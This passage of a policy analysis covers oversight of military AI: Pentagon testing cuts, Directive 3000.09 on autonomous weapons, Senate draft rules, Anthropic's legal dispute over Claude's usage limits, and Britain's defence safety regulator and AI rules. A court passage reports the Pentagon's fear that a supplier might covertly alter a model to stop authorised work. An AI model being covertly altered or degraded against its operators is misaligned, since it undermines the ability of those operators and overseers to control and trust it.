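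A commercial language model added to software that troops already use may also escape the strongest checks. This matters because a model can affect targeting without being a weapon ordered in batches, as Claude's role in Maven shows. The director can designate a cheap but dangerous system as a major programme, but for new software this would not restore the power to approve test plans. A director with 45 civilian posts also has good reason to use this power of designation sparingly.

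The law still requires an operational test and a report to Congress for older weapon programmes, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot cancel either. Congress itself exempted new software from these requirements.

### Hidden reports and section 212

On July 30, 2026, the test office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. A department official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The worry is reasonable, because a computer can combine details that are harmless separately, but the reports were unclassified and had been public for years, so adversaries have had plenty of time to copy them. POGO found the files still at their old web addresses in mid-August and republished them.

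Congress had tried to prevent this kind of secrecy. The law requires an unclassified version of any restricted annual report, and in 2022 Congress specified that this version must have no limits on distribution. POGO points to another statute that requires the department to post online the reports it sends to Congress.

The compromise defence bill for 2027 addresses both the missing reports and the cuts. Section 212 of the December 8 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), covers the office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports". The House committee's June version, in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), covered only the deputies, requiring enough of them to supervise the office, all from the Senior Executive Service, the government's top civilian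 rank.

The old deputies had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services, and they kept the office running when administrations changed. After the cuts, lower-ranking action officers did the deputies' work on top of their own. Restoring the senior posts would make it harder for a general to ignore an unwelcome question. But the House wording set no minimum number of deputies or action officers, so a future Secretary could still decide how few were "sufficient".

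Section 218 of the compromise bill would also revise the new route for software. The Senate committee's draft would have expanded the office's job to include checking, in realistic conditions, that autonomous weapons work as expected. That would close part of the gap for AI, but only if the office had staff who could do the checks.

### The six tests

The services largely decide what a weapon must do, while the director sets policy for operational testing. Since December 2025, the director must also make testing support the objectives of the department's buying system. CustomsMobile's *Objectives of the defense acquisition system* lists the first objective as "expeditiously" providing the armed forces with the capabilities they need. Those capabilities must also let the forces "operate effectively", so the director can still object to a weapon that doesn't work. But Congress has made speed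 one of its independent tester's goals, and the office's website now carries the motto "Weapons That Work — Faster".

The director can delay a traditional weapon by refusing to approve its test plan. Once the tests are over and Congress has the report, only the department's leaders or Congress can stop the weapon. For new software, the director cannot even delay the tests.

Congress sets the office's budget, but the Secretary proposes the amount and has shown that he can remove most of the staff. Each weapon program pays for its own required operational tests, so its managers have a reason to want fewer tests.

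The president can dismiss the director at any time, but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director has no fixed term and less job security than the admiral who runs the Navy's reactors. When Hegseth ordered the cuts, he also chose a Navy testing official, Carroll Quade, to perform the director's duties and carry out the cuts. The Senate must confirm a director, but that did not prevent Hegseth from installing an acting head when independence mattered most.

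The law gives the office broad access to data, but the office depended on a contractor to use that access. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, manages the department's raw test data. Hegseth's order interrupted the institute's contract, which disrupted the testers' access for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified work. The weapons-plant safety board has had to fight officials who refused its requests, whereas the department disrupted the testers' access without refusing any request.

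The director reports findings to the Secretary and Congress, and under the law an unclassified version of the annual report is meant to be public. The annual report must also assess the year's waivers of testing requirements. If the Barrier Removal Board waives a test that only department policy requires, Congress may learn of it from that report.

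## Limits on autonomous weapons: written by the department, by Congress and by a supplier

The Pentagon's test office examines weapons of every kind, but the department has a separate policy for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. In June 2026 a Senate committee drafted a law to govern these weapons. A few months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had refused to let the department use its model Claude for them. The department, Congress and the supplier differ greatly in what limits they can enforce and whom they answer to.

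### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. But if the operator tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, it counts as autonomous because it picks the individual targets.

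The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. It requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without approving each shot. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any radar vehicle it finds in a certain valley during the next hour might satisfy the rule, provided the commander understands what the drone can recognise and what else might be in the valley.

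This flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew facing thirty incoming missiles has no time to approve each shot, while officers planning a strike in a city may have hours. But because the department decides what is appropriate, an outsider can't easily tell when it has broken its own rule.

Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the written one. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official as saying in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the directive had no such requirement and never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't use it either. The official may have been describing what the armed forces actually do. That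 is somewhat reassuring, but the department could change its practice without changing the directive.

#### Two reviews, and who conducts them

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development starts once engineers have a preliminary design.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
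| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The finished system, its controls and the training demonstrably allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the system in realistic conditions and shown that staff can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials must also check that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop or prompt the operator for more instructions.

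Two of these officials are also responsible for adoption. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, supervises the AI office, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment oversees how the department buys weapons. But each review needs three signatures, including those of the policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman, the country's second-ranking military officer. Neither of them runs the programmes under review, and either could block a weapon that the official in charge of technology or purchasing wanted. This makes the review more independent than the Responsible AI specialists, although everyone involved still serves under a Secretary who wants speed. The approvers also depend on the AI office for part of their evidence, because it writes the guidance on how to test AI in these weapons.

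The directive closes one gap in the test office's powers, because the senior review applies to any weapon that enters operational use, including prototypes, however the department buys it. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or environment change "substantially". The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", which matters for AI models that suppliers update often.

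The service that wants the weapon submits it for review. If the service isn't sure whether a review is necessary, it can ask a working group that includes the AI office, the test office and the department's lawyers.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, such as ship guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, as long as a person supervises them and can step in. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, and the directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. People select the targets in Maven, so it would not need a senior review even if the department counted it as part of a weapon. Directive 3000.09 therefore did not require senior officials to approve Maven before US forces used it in Iran.

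#### Waivers and what outsiders learn

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary to waive them in a case of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require other precautions in place of the reviews. However, the waiver covers only the senior officials' approval and checks, so the separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply.

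Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may also be able to waive the review, because Directive 3000.09 is not a statute. The 2026 defence act requires notice to Congress of waivers under the directive, but it is unclear whether this covers waivers the board grants under its own powers.

Congress's defence act for 2024 already requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The act for 2025 requires an annual report until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

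The public learns much less. Officials repeatedly declined to tell the defence technology news site DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review. As of March 2026, senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States had developed any lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders therefore can't know whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, or whether the armed forces avoid proposing weapons that would fail it.

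### The revision due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, his June 5 memorandum on AI and national security, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy. Because that policy calls for both removing unnecessary barriers and keeping AI reliable and controllable, Hegseth could make the directive looser or stricter and still claim to be following the order.

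No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have finished one without publishing it, in which case it would still have to inform the defence committees. Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11 on the same timetable, and the annex could contain rules on these weapons.

A late revision is not necessarily bad for safety, because the 2023 limits stay in force until someone replaces them. But work on using the weapons has continued. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

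Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if its revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or gave commanders less room for judgment. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that innovation could make any new policy outdated within six months, and that the United States had to be able to respond to its adversaries' new weapons.

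Michael Horowitz, who led work on the previous revision under President Biden, was less worried than Gallego about the update. He told NOTUS he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, and that the 2023 version could adapt to new technology. He is defending a text he helped write, but the directive's history partly supports his view. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considered both versions inadequate, said the 2023 revision did not radically change the original policy. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added no major new limits and made the path to approval clearer, with a flowchart and a working group to advise developers. A clear rule like this can help both adoption and safety, because developers know what evidence they will need.

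Still, the troops' wish for reliable weapons does less to protect strangers from rare errors. Horowitz himself thought Congress should require by law that humans make decisions about the use of force.

### The Senate committee's rules

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted a section on autonomous weapons that largely followed a bill introduced two days earlier by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft also used parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, to guarantee "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

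The Arms Control Association describes the main rules. The draft would:

- put the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing;
- require weapons to allow human supervision, a way to intervene or stop an attack, and a fail-safe that lets people take manual control;
- require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
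- ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Putting the review into law would protect it from the Barrier Removal Board. The deputy secretary could then waive it only if the law allowed waivers.

The repository could help avoid a repeat of Three Mile Island, where nobody had connected earlier malfunctions at other plants. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters, and officials can study them without anyone having died. Records of target selection would help investigators after a strike like the one on the school in Minab, although a log of an AI model's inputs and outputs may not show why the model made a mistake.

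NOTUS points out that the bill does not define the human judgment it requires. The rules on supervision and intervention specify what controls a weapon must have, but not how carefully anyone must use them. An operator with a working stop button but only three seconds to decide might comply with the bill without exercising much judgment.

The requirement for a way to intervene also conflicts with a major military reason for building these weapons. As the Congressional Research Service explains, autonomous weapons could keep working where an enemy has disrupted communications. If a drone loses contact with its operator, nobody can order it to stop. Engineers could program it to stop attacking whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy could disarm it by jamming its radio. Congress would have to decide whether human control is worth that disadvantage, and it might decide differently for attacks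 on warships at sea than for attacks on vehicles in a town.

The nuclear ban is much clearer because it forbids a particular kind of decision rather than depending on what someone considers appropriate. It is also narrow. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets as well.

The committee also promoted the technology. In its draft, it urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. Congress's old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy similarly supervised reactor safety while pressing for more reactors. This dual role is less of a problem in a legislature, which has to weigh competing aims, than in an agency. But it means Congress might not defend its safety rules very firmly if they started to delay weapons.

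#### The compromise bill

On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee released the compromise version of the bill, as Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. It is unclear whether the Senate committee's general rules on autonomous weapons survived. The contents list in the U.S. House of Representatives text includes several sections on autonomy under procurement, research and testing. One sets standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, and another sets "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed ships. Judging by their headings, these sections appear to set technical standards for particular systems rather than a general limit.

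None of the section headings in those parts mentions human judgment, a repository of incidents or nuclear launch. One mentions a repository for tests and evaluations, but that is different from a record of failures in use. The Senate's rules could still appear in a later part of the bill, so the missing headings don't prove that negotiators dropped them. If they did, Directive 3000.09 would remain mostly department policy, and Congress would keep only the rights to information it had already given itself.

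### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. These bans conflicted with Hegseth's January 2026 order that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

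On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The measures also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

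The department wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose. One argument for this was that elected officials, not software companies, answer to voters. There was also a practical worry that a supplier that objected to an operation might change its model so that the model couldn't do the work.

Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The safety argument for such a limit is that a supplier knows how it trained a model and has often seen it fail, so it may recognise an unsuitable use better than the customer can. If a company gives up military business to keep a limit, that is also stronger evidence that it takes the limit seriously than an assurance from a promoter of military AI, although the company may also hope to gain a good reputation elsewhere.

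The two sides may have disagreed more about who should decide on future operations than about current ones. If a human is always in the loop, as the department's official told NOTUS, the ban on autonomous warfare would have changed little about current operations. But the directive permits autonomous weapons, so the ban could have become an obstacle if the department had later wanted to put Claude in one.

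The ban also did not cover everything that worries critics. US forces used Claude during the opening of the Iran campaign on February 28, two days after Anthropic's refusal. People selected the targets, so this was not autonomous warfare as the directive defines it. Anthropic's limits would not have stopped an analyst from accepting a bad suggestion or relying on an old record.

The timing supports the department's argument that it had come to depend on a supplier whose terms it could not control. But it also weakens the claim that Claude was a security risk, since the department used the model in a war that week and then allowed up to six months to remove it.

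Hegseth could also have let the contract end and bought models from someone else. The risk label went further because it affected Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. The Arms Control Association describes the measures as "unprecedented coercive actions" against a prominent American technology company. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that insisting on a limit might lose them more than one contract.

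#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The company argued that the label was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the Constitution.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

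On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk the law covered. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate the model's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

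The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude, even though it lost the case over its other designation. After the September ruling, Anthropic said that it disagreed and was considering further review.

The appeals court found it reasonable to fear what Anthropic might do, but did not find that the company had sabotaged anything. It also did not decide whether Claude would be safe in an autonomous weapon or whether Anthropic's limits were wise. The two rulings suggest that the government may not punish a supplier for its opinions, but may exclude its product if there is reason to think the supplier would act on them. A company that argues publicly for a limit may find it hard to show that it would not act on that opinion.

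### Eight suppliers and an order to end contracts

In May, the department went from one supplier of frontier models to eight on its most highly classified networks, which made it less dependent on any one company. NSPM-11 then ordered the department and the intelligence agencies to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers.

Apart from the dispute, having more suppliers is sensible because one company's failure would do less damage. It also weakens any limit that a single company writes, because a department with eight suppliers can turn to the other seven instead of negotiating. A shared limit would be harder to avoid, but each company would have a commercial reason to be the first to abandon it.

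In NSPM-11, the White House also told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from enforcing its limits by switching a model off. The rule on modifications could also help safety, because testers need to know when a model has changed. That will depend on whether someone tests the new version before the government approves it.

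Trump ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The order also covers their work as subcontractors. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the order targets companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and that many see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

The text is broader than that, because the policies include reliability and respect for Americans' privacy. An agency could use the same order against a company that kept supplying unreliable models. The agency can also make temporary exceptions, for example to meet an urgent operational need or to test a company's models. So the government could still examine the technology of a supplier that loses its contracts.

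### Who can change each limit

| | Directive 3000.09 | A law | A supplier's contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The deputy secretary, or the officials above | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without the president | The supplier and the department, by agreement |
| Who can grant an exception | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need | Only someone the law names | The supplier |
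| Who learns of a change | The defence committees, within 30 days | Everyone, unless part of it is classified | The two parties, unless one speaks out |
| What it covers | Most autonomous weapons in the department | Whatever Congress chooses | One company's products |
| Whom its author answers to | The Secretary and the president | Voters | Owners and customers |

A deputy secretary can change the directive with one signature. Carter issued the original in that post, and Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version in the same post. Even so, its main ideas lasted for more than ten years under presidents of both parties. That stability may have depended on leaders who saw little need to change the policy, and the current leaders have ordered a revision.

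The directive has some democratic legitimacy because the officials who write it work for an elected president. But the department does not disclose which weapons it has reviewed, which makes it harder for voters to judge those officials.

A law is much harder to change and has the best democratic standing, since elected representatives debate and vote on it. But the department interprets its wording. If Congress adopted "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", the department could lower its standard without any change to the law. Precise rules about who must approve a weapon, what records the department must keep and who must see them would be harder to reinterpret. They would also go out of date more slowly than rules about a particular technology, which would ease Rounds's concern about laws becoming outdated. Congress could use each year's defence bill to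 correct mistakes.

Anthropic's limit banned a use that the directive allows. But nobody elected the company, and it had already loosened other terms for national security customers without needing anyone else's permission. It would also have had trouble detecting violations, since much of the department's work is secret.

This does not always make the limit undemocratic. If a company declines to supply one kind of weapon, the government can still buy it from a competitor or build its own. The objection becomes serious when the government has no good alternative, because the company then decides what the armed forces are able to do. With eight suppliers, one company's limit is easier to justify democratically, but it is also much less likely to stop the government from getting the weapon.

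## Britain's Ministry of Defence: a safety regulator inside the ministry

Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own safety regulator, the Defence Safety Authority, which can order a unit to stop flying. The Pentagon's test office has no comparable power, although both bodies sit inside the department they check. The British arrangement grew out of an aircraft accident in 2006, and the ministry has not extended it to AI as such.

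### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a London barrister, to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger in an aircraft type in service since 1979.

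In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) most harshly criticised the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show with evidence that it was safe enough for its job, calling it "lamentable". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and the ministry's Nimrod project team drew it up, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for so long. QinetiQ supported the work without properly checking it, so having an independent adviser made no difference.

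Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's cuts and reorganisations between 1998 and 2006. The ministry had told its logistics organisation to reduce costs by a fifth, and officers learned that managing a budget did more for their careers than worrying about airworthiness, an aircraft's fitness to fly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect, since a saving appears in this year's accounts and a missed hazard may not appear for decades. The cuts help explain why the people writing the safety case missed the hazard, but not why it existed, because the design was much older.

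Responsibility for airworthiness was also scattered, with no single body independent of the people who bought and flew the aircraft. Haddon-Cave recommended one regulator for all three services and the procurement organisation. It would report directly to the Second Permanent Secretary, the ministry's second most senior civil servant. Haddon-Cave (2009) states in *Nimrod Review* that the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations.

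### A regulator that can stop things

The Military Aviation Authority opened on April 1, 2010. Its charter called it "independent and autonomous" but kept it within the Ministry of Defence. On April 1, 2015, the ministry put it and the other military safety regulators under a new Defence Safety Authority, which covers ships, land vehicles, explosives, nuclear safety and fire as well as aircraft. Lord Levene had recommended the change in a 2011 report on defence reform, according to the ministry's *New Defence Safety Authority launched today*.

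The Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) makes the authority's Director General answerable to the Secretary of State for Defence through the Second Permanent Secretary. This keeps the post separate from the commanders and project managers it regulates. If the Director General thinks the ministry is not dealing with a safety concern, the charter gives them the right to take it directly to the Secretary of State.

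The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 01.3 Enforcement* (2025) describes two orders that stop an activity. A regulator can issue a Prohibit Notice if the risk is too high for the activity to start or continue. An inspector who sees an immediate risk to life can issue an Immediate Stop Notice on the spot, even verbally. Neither order requires a breach of the rules or the Director General's approval. Whoever receives one can appeal, but must normally stop the activity during the appeal.

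The exception is an "operational imperative", which lets an authorised commander carry on if the military benefit outweighs the remaining risk. This is reasonable, because troops under fire may be safer in a faulty vehicle than on foot. But the exception has no time limit under the standard, and it leaves the regulator weakest during operations, when commanders have the most reason to take risks.

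The authority also investigates accidents. A specialist branch looks for causes without assigning blame, and the Director General convenes formal inquiries into deaths, serious injuries and major losses of equipment. The authority publishes many of the resulting reports and can warn units about a danger before an inquiry ends. One obvious weakness is that the Director General has to approve the inquiry panel even when the authority's own poor rules or careless inspections may have contributed to the accident.

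### Did safety improve?

In a 2013 speech, reproduced in Judiciary UK's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave praised the aviation regulator as "well on the way to building a world-class organization". But he had recommended creating it, and it was only three years old.

The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) records that two members of the armed forces died in safety-related accidents that year. This was slightly fewer than in either of the previous two years, but numbers this small can change by chance. The authority also graded safety at eight defence organisations. None reached "substantial" assurance, three received "moderate" and five received "limited", the next grade down.

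The ministry is slow to fix what the authority finds. It closed 124 inquiry recommendations during the year while inquiries added 51, which left 394 open. If both rates held, clearing the backlog would take more than five years. Open enforcement actions rose from 35 to 44, and one naval support organisation has been under an order to improve since 2021.

Some of the authority's criticisms resemble those in the Nimrod review. The authority found that organisations tended to mistake having committees and internal paperwork for controlling risk. Most failures came from people not following existing policy, and a shortage of qualified staff made this worse almost everywhere.

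The regulator does use its powers. During the year it stopped all crewed flying at one air force unit. It had raised serious concerns about the navy's submarine force the year before, and it called the navy's response "first-class". These cases show that an internal regulator can interrupt military work and sometimes get results, but not how many accidents it has prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. The evidence is stronger on openness, since the ministry lets the regulator publish poor grades for the army and navy.

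### Who approves military AI

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published an ethical policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, alongside a plan for adopting AI. Its five principles resemble the Pentagon's. They require staff to consider a system's effects on people, keep humans responsible for it, understand it well enough, reduce bias and harm, and make sure it is reliable.

The detailed rules followed in November 2024 in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Every AI project in its scope needs an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it:

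| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A senior body for the whole ministry, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other organisation running the project |

This gives officials a clearer procedure than the Pentagon's Responsible AI guidance does, but the rating measures the risk that remains after precautions. Suppose a team builds software that ranks targets in drone video. The team rates the risk as severe, then adds a check by a human analyst and lowers the rating to major. The project no longer needs the Second Permanent Secretary's approval, even though the check does little to reduce the risk if the analyst usually accepts whatever the software suggests.

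JSP 936 also requires people to safely halt a system that is causing severe harm or presents a catastrophic risk. It doesn't name an official outside the project who can order a halt. A project that can't meet a requirement may "tailor" it, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk. These terms are stricter than those of the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, but the team does not always need permission from outside the team.

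Some requirements are also vague. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that projects must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", although a system that tested well can fail six months into use. The cover note to JSP 936 describes the rules as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development.

#### The officials in charge

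Two teams manage JSP 936. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets AI policy and strategy, including ethics policy, and the Defence AI Centre gives technical guidance and helps the rest of the ministry use AI. Both therefore have a dual mandate much like that of the Pentagon's AI office. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) likewise argues that responsible AI policies speed adoption.

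Seventeen defence organisations have also each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that the organisation has suitable procedures and training. These officers do not test or certify systems. Each organisation sends the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement backed by evidence. One of the 17 is the Defence Safety Authority, which has to follow the AI policy like the others.

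The ministry gets outside advice from an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021, whose members come from defence, universities, industry and civil society and include critics. The panel helped develop the five principles and has reviewed draft policies and real cases. It only advises, and it had met ten times by October 2025. At one meeting, officials asked about putting JSP 936 into practice and said they did not want comments on its text at that point, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). Practical advice is useful, but a panel that meets two or three times a year can't examine many systems.

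### More money for AI, and a reorganisation

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for much greater use of autonomy and a protected fund for AI. It also announced a £1 billion Digital Targeting Web, planned for 2027, to link sensors to weapons so that commanders can decide faster. Mishcon de Reya's *Strategic Defence Review* reports that the ministry promised to spend at least a tenth of its equipment budget on new technology. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says that Andy Burnham's new government has since "doubled down" on military AI.

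The ministry was reorganising at the same time, and a new operating model took effect on April 1, 2026. The Defence Safety Authority welcomed the chance to clarify who is responsible for safety, but warned that many of the new arrangements were largely untested. It had seen the ministry's senior safety committee take little collective action in response to its previous annual report. The reorganisation may also change the "duty holder" system, created after the Nimrod review, which makes named people responsible for risks to life. The authority wants clear evidence before anyone changes that system.

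It also criticised the way the ministry buys new technology. Organisations with little experience of safety work sometimes try to bypass the usual checks, and equipment that does not comply with the law has entered service as a result, with small drones the main example. But the aviation regulator has also helped people move quickly, giving one specialist unit a special clearance to test and field new small drones after the unit's leaders had worked with the regulator from the start. That supports the Pentagon's claim that safety and speed can go together, although here the safety staff worked for a regulator that could have refused the clearance.

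No published reform appears to have created a similar regulator for AI.

### Where the safety regulator's authority ends

The Defence Safety Authority regulates AI that could make equipment dangerous. The Military Aviation Authority's notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) explains how this works for AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. For certified aircraft, applicants should get the regulator's agreement on how they will show that the AI is safe.

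The aviation regulator recommends that early systems use models that stay fixed after training, with conventional software to keep the aircraft within safe bounds. A system that keeps adjusting its own behaviour would be much harder to certify. The regulator accepts that nobody can test an AI system in every foreseeable condition, so it advises designers to give the system less critical jobs where they can and to plan for odd behaviour. This cautious, practical advice comes from people who know aircraft, and a general AI office would find it hard to match.

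But the notice is not specifically aimed at AI for logistics or office work, and the authority's charter covers only health, safety and environmental protection. JSP 936 gives the authority no role in approving AI. The authority's latest annual report has a section on new technology but none on AI.

If a British headquarters used AI to rank targets, relied on an old record and struck a school, as US forces did in Minab, the aircraft and missile might have worked perfectly. The strike would then probably fall outside the safety regulator's remit, because its inquiries deal with accidents, not the choice of targets. JSP 936 does apply to such software, and under it teams should consider civilians and even the targets of an attack. The officials who promote AI are therefore also responsible for the rules that protect those people. The regulator has the power to halt activities, but it mostly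 protects people from faulty equipment and unsafe work.

The public might not learn much about such a strike either. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

The authority's remit could grow. It can already write rules where the law leaves a gap or an activity is especially risky, which might let it regulate AI that endangers people during military training. The Secretary of State can amend its charter without a vote in Parliament, and so could add AI used in targeting. The authority would then need experts in machine learning, but it already has trouble filling some of its posts.

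### The six tests

The safety regulators write and enforce the detailed military safety rules, within policy set by another part of the ministry. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Defence AI Centre write the limits on AI and also support its adoption.

Safety inspectors can stop dangerous equipment or activities, unless a commander invokes an operational imperative. For AI specifically, senior officials can refuse to approve a risky project, but once it is approved, stopping it is mainly up to the organisation using the system.

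The charter promises the safety authority "sufficient resources" but doesn't specify the amount or who decides it. The same omission let Hegseth cut the Pentagon's test office. The authority's fire regulator has vacant posts. Some Responsible AI Senior Officers rely on technical experts who have other main jobs, and all the officers' statements mentioned the need for more skilled people.

The Secretary of State confirms the appointment of the Director General, who must be a senior military officer. The charter sets no fixed term and gives no protection against dismissal. Each defence organisation chooses its own Responsible AI Senior Officer, so the officer who reviews an AI system works for the organisation that wants it.

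The safety authority collects its own evidence through inspections and accident investigations. JSP 936 requires separate data for a separate team to use in checking a trained model, which should catch some errors that developers miss. But it only recommends an independent ethics check for large or risky projects. According to Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, the ministry also has no central record of AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output.

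The Secretary of State and the public see the safety authority's annual report, though the assessment of the nuclear organisation is classified. The yearly AI statements go to the Second Permanent Secretary, and the public gets a short summary. The safety report grades organisations by name and describes their failings. The AI summary gives no grades, concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", and commits the ministry to acting on recommendations it does not list.

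## Separate institutions or protected reviewers: the arrangements compared for military AI

Britain's safety authority is part of the defence ministry and can ground military aircraft, while the Pentagon's Responsible AI specialists appear to have no power to hold back even a chatbot. A reviewer's power therefore depends on more than whether it sits inside or outside the department. In the table, the first row describes the Atomic Energy Commission after 1961, and the offshore row describes the agency that the Interior Department broke up after Deepwater Horizon.

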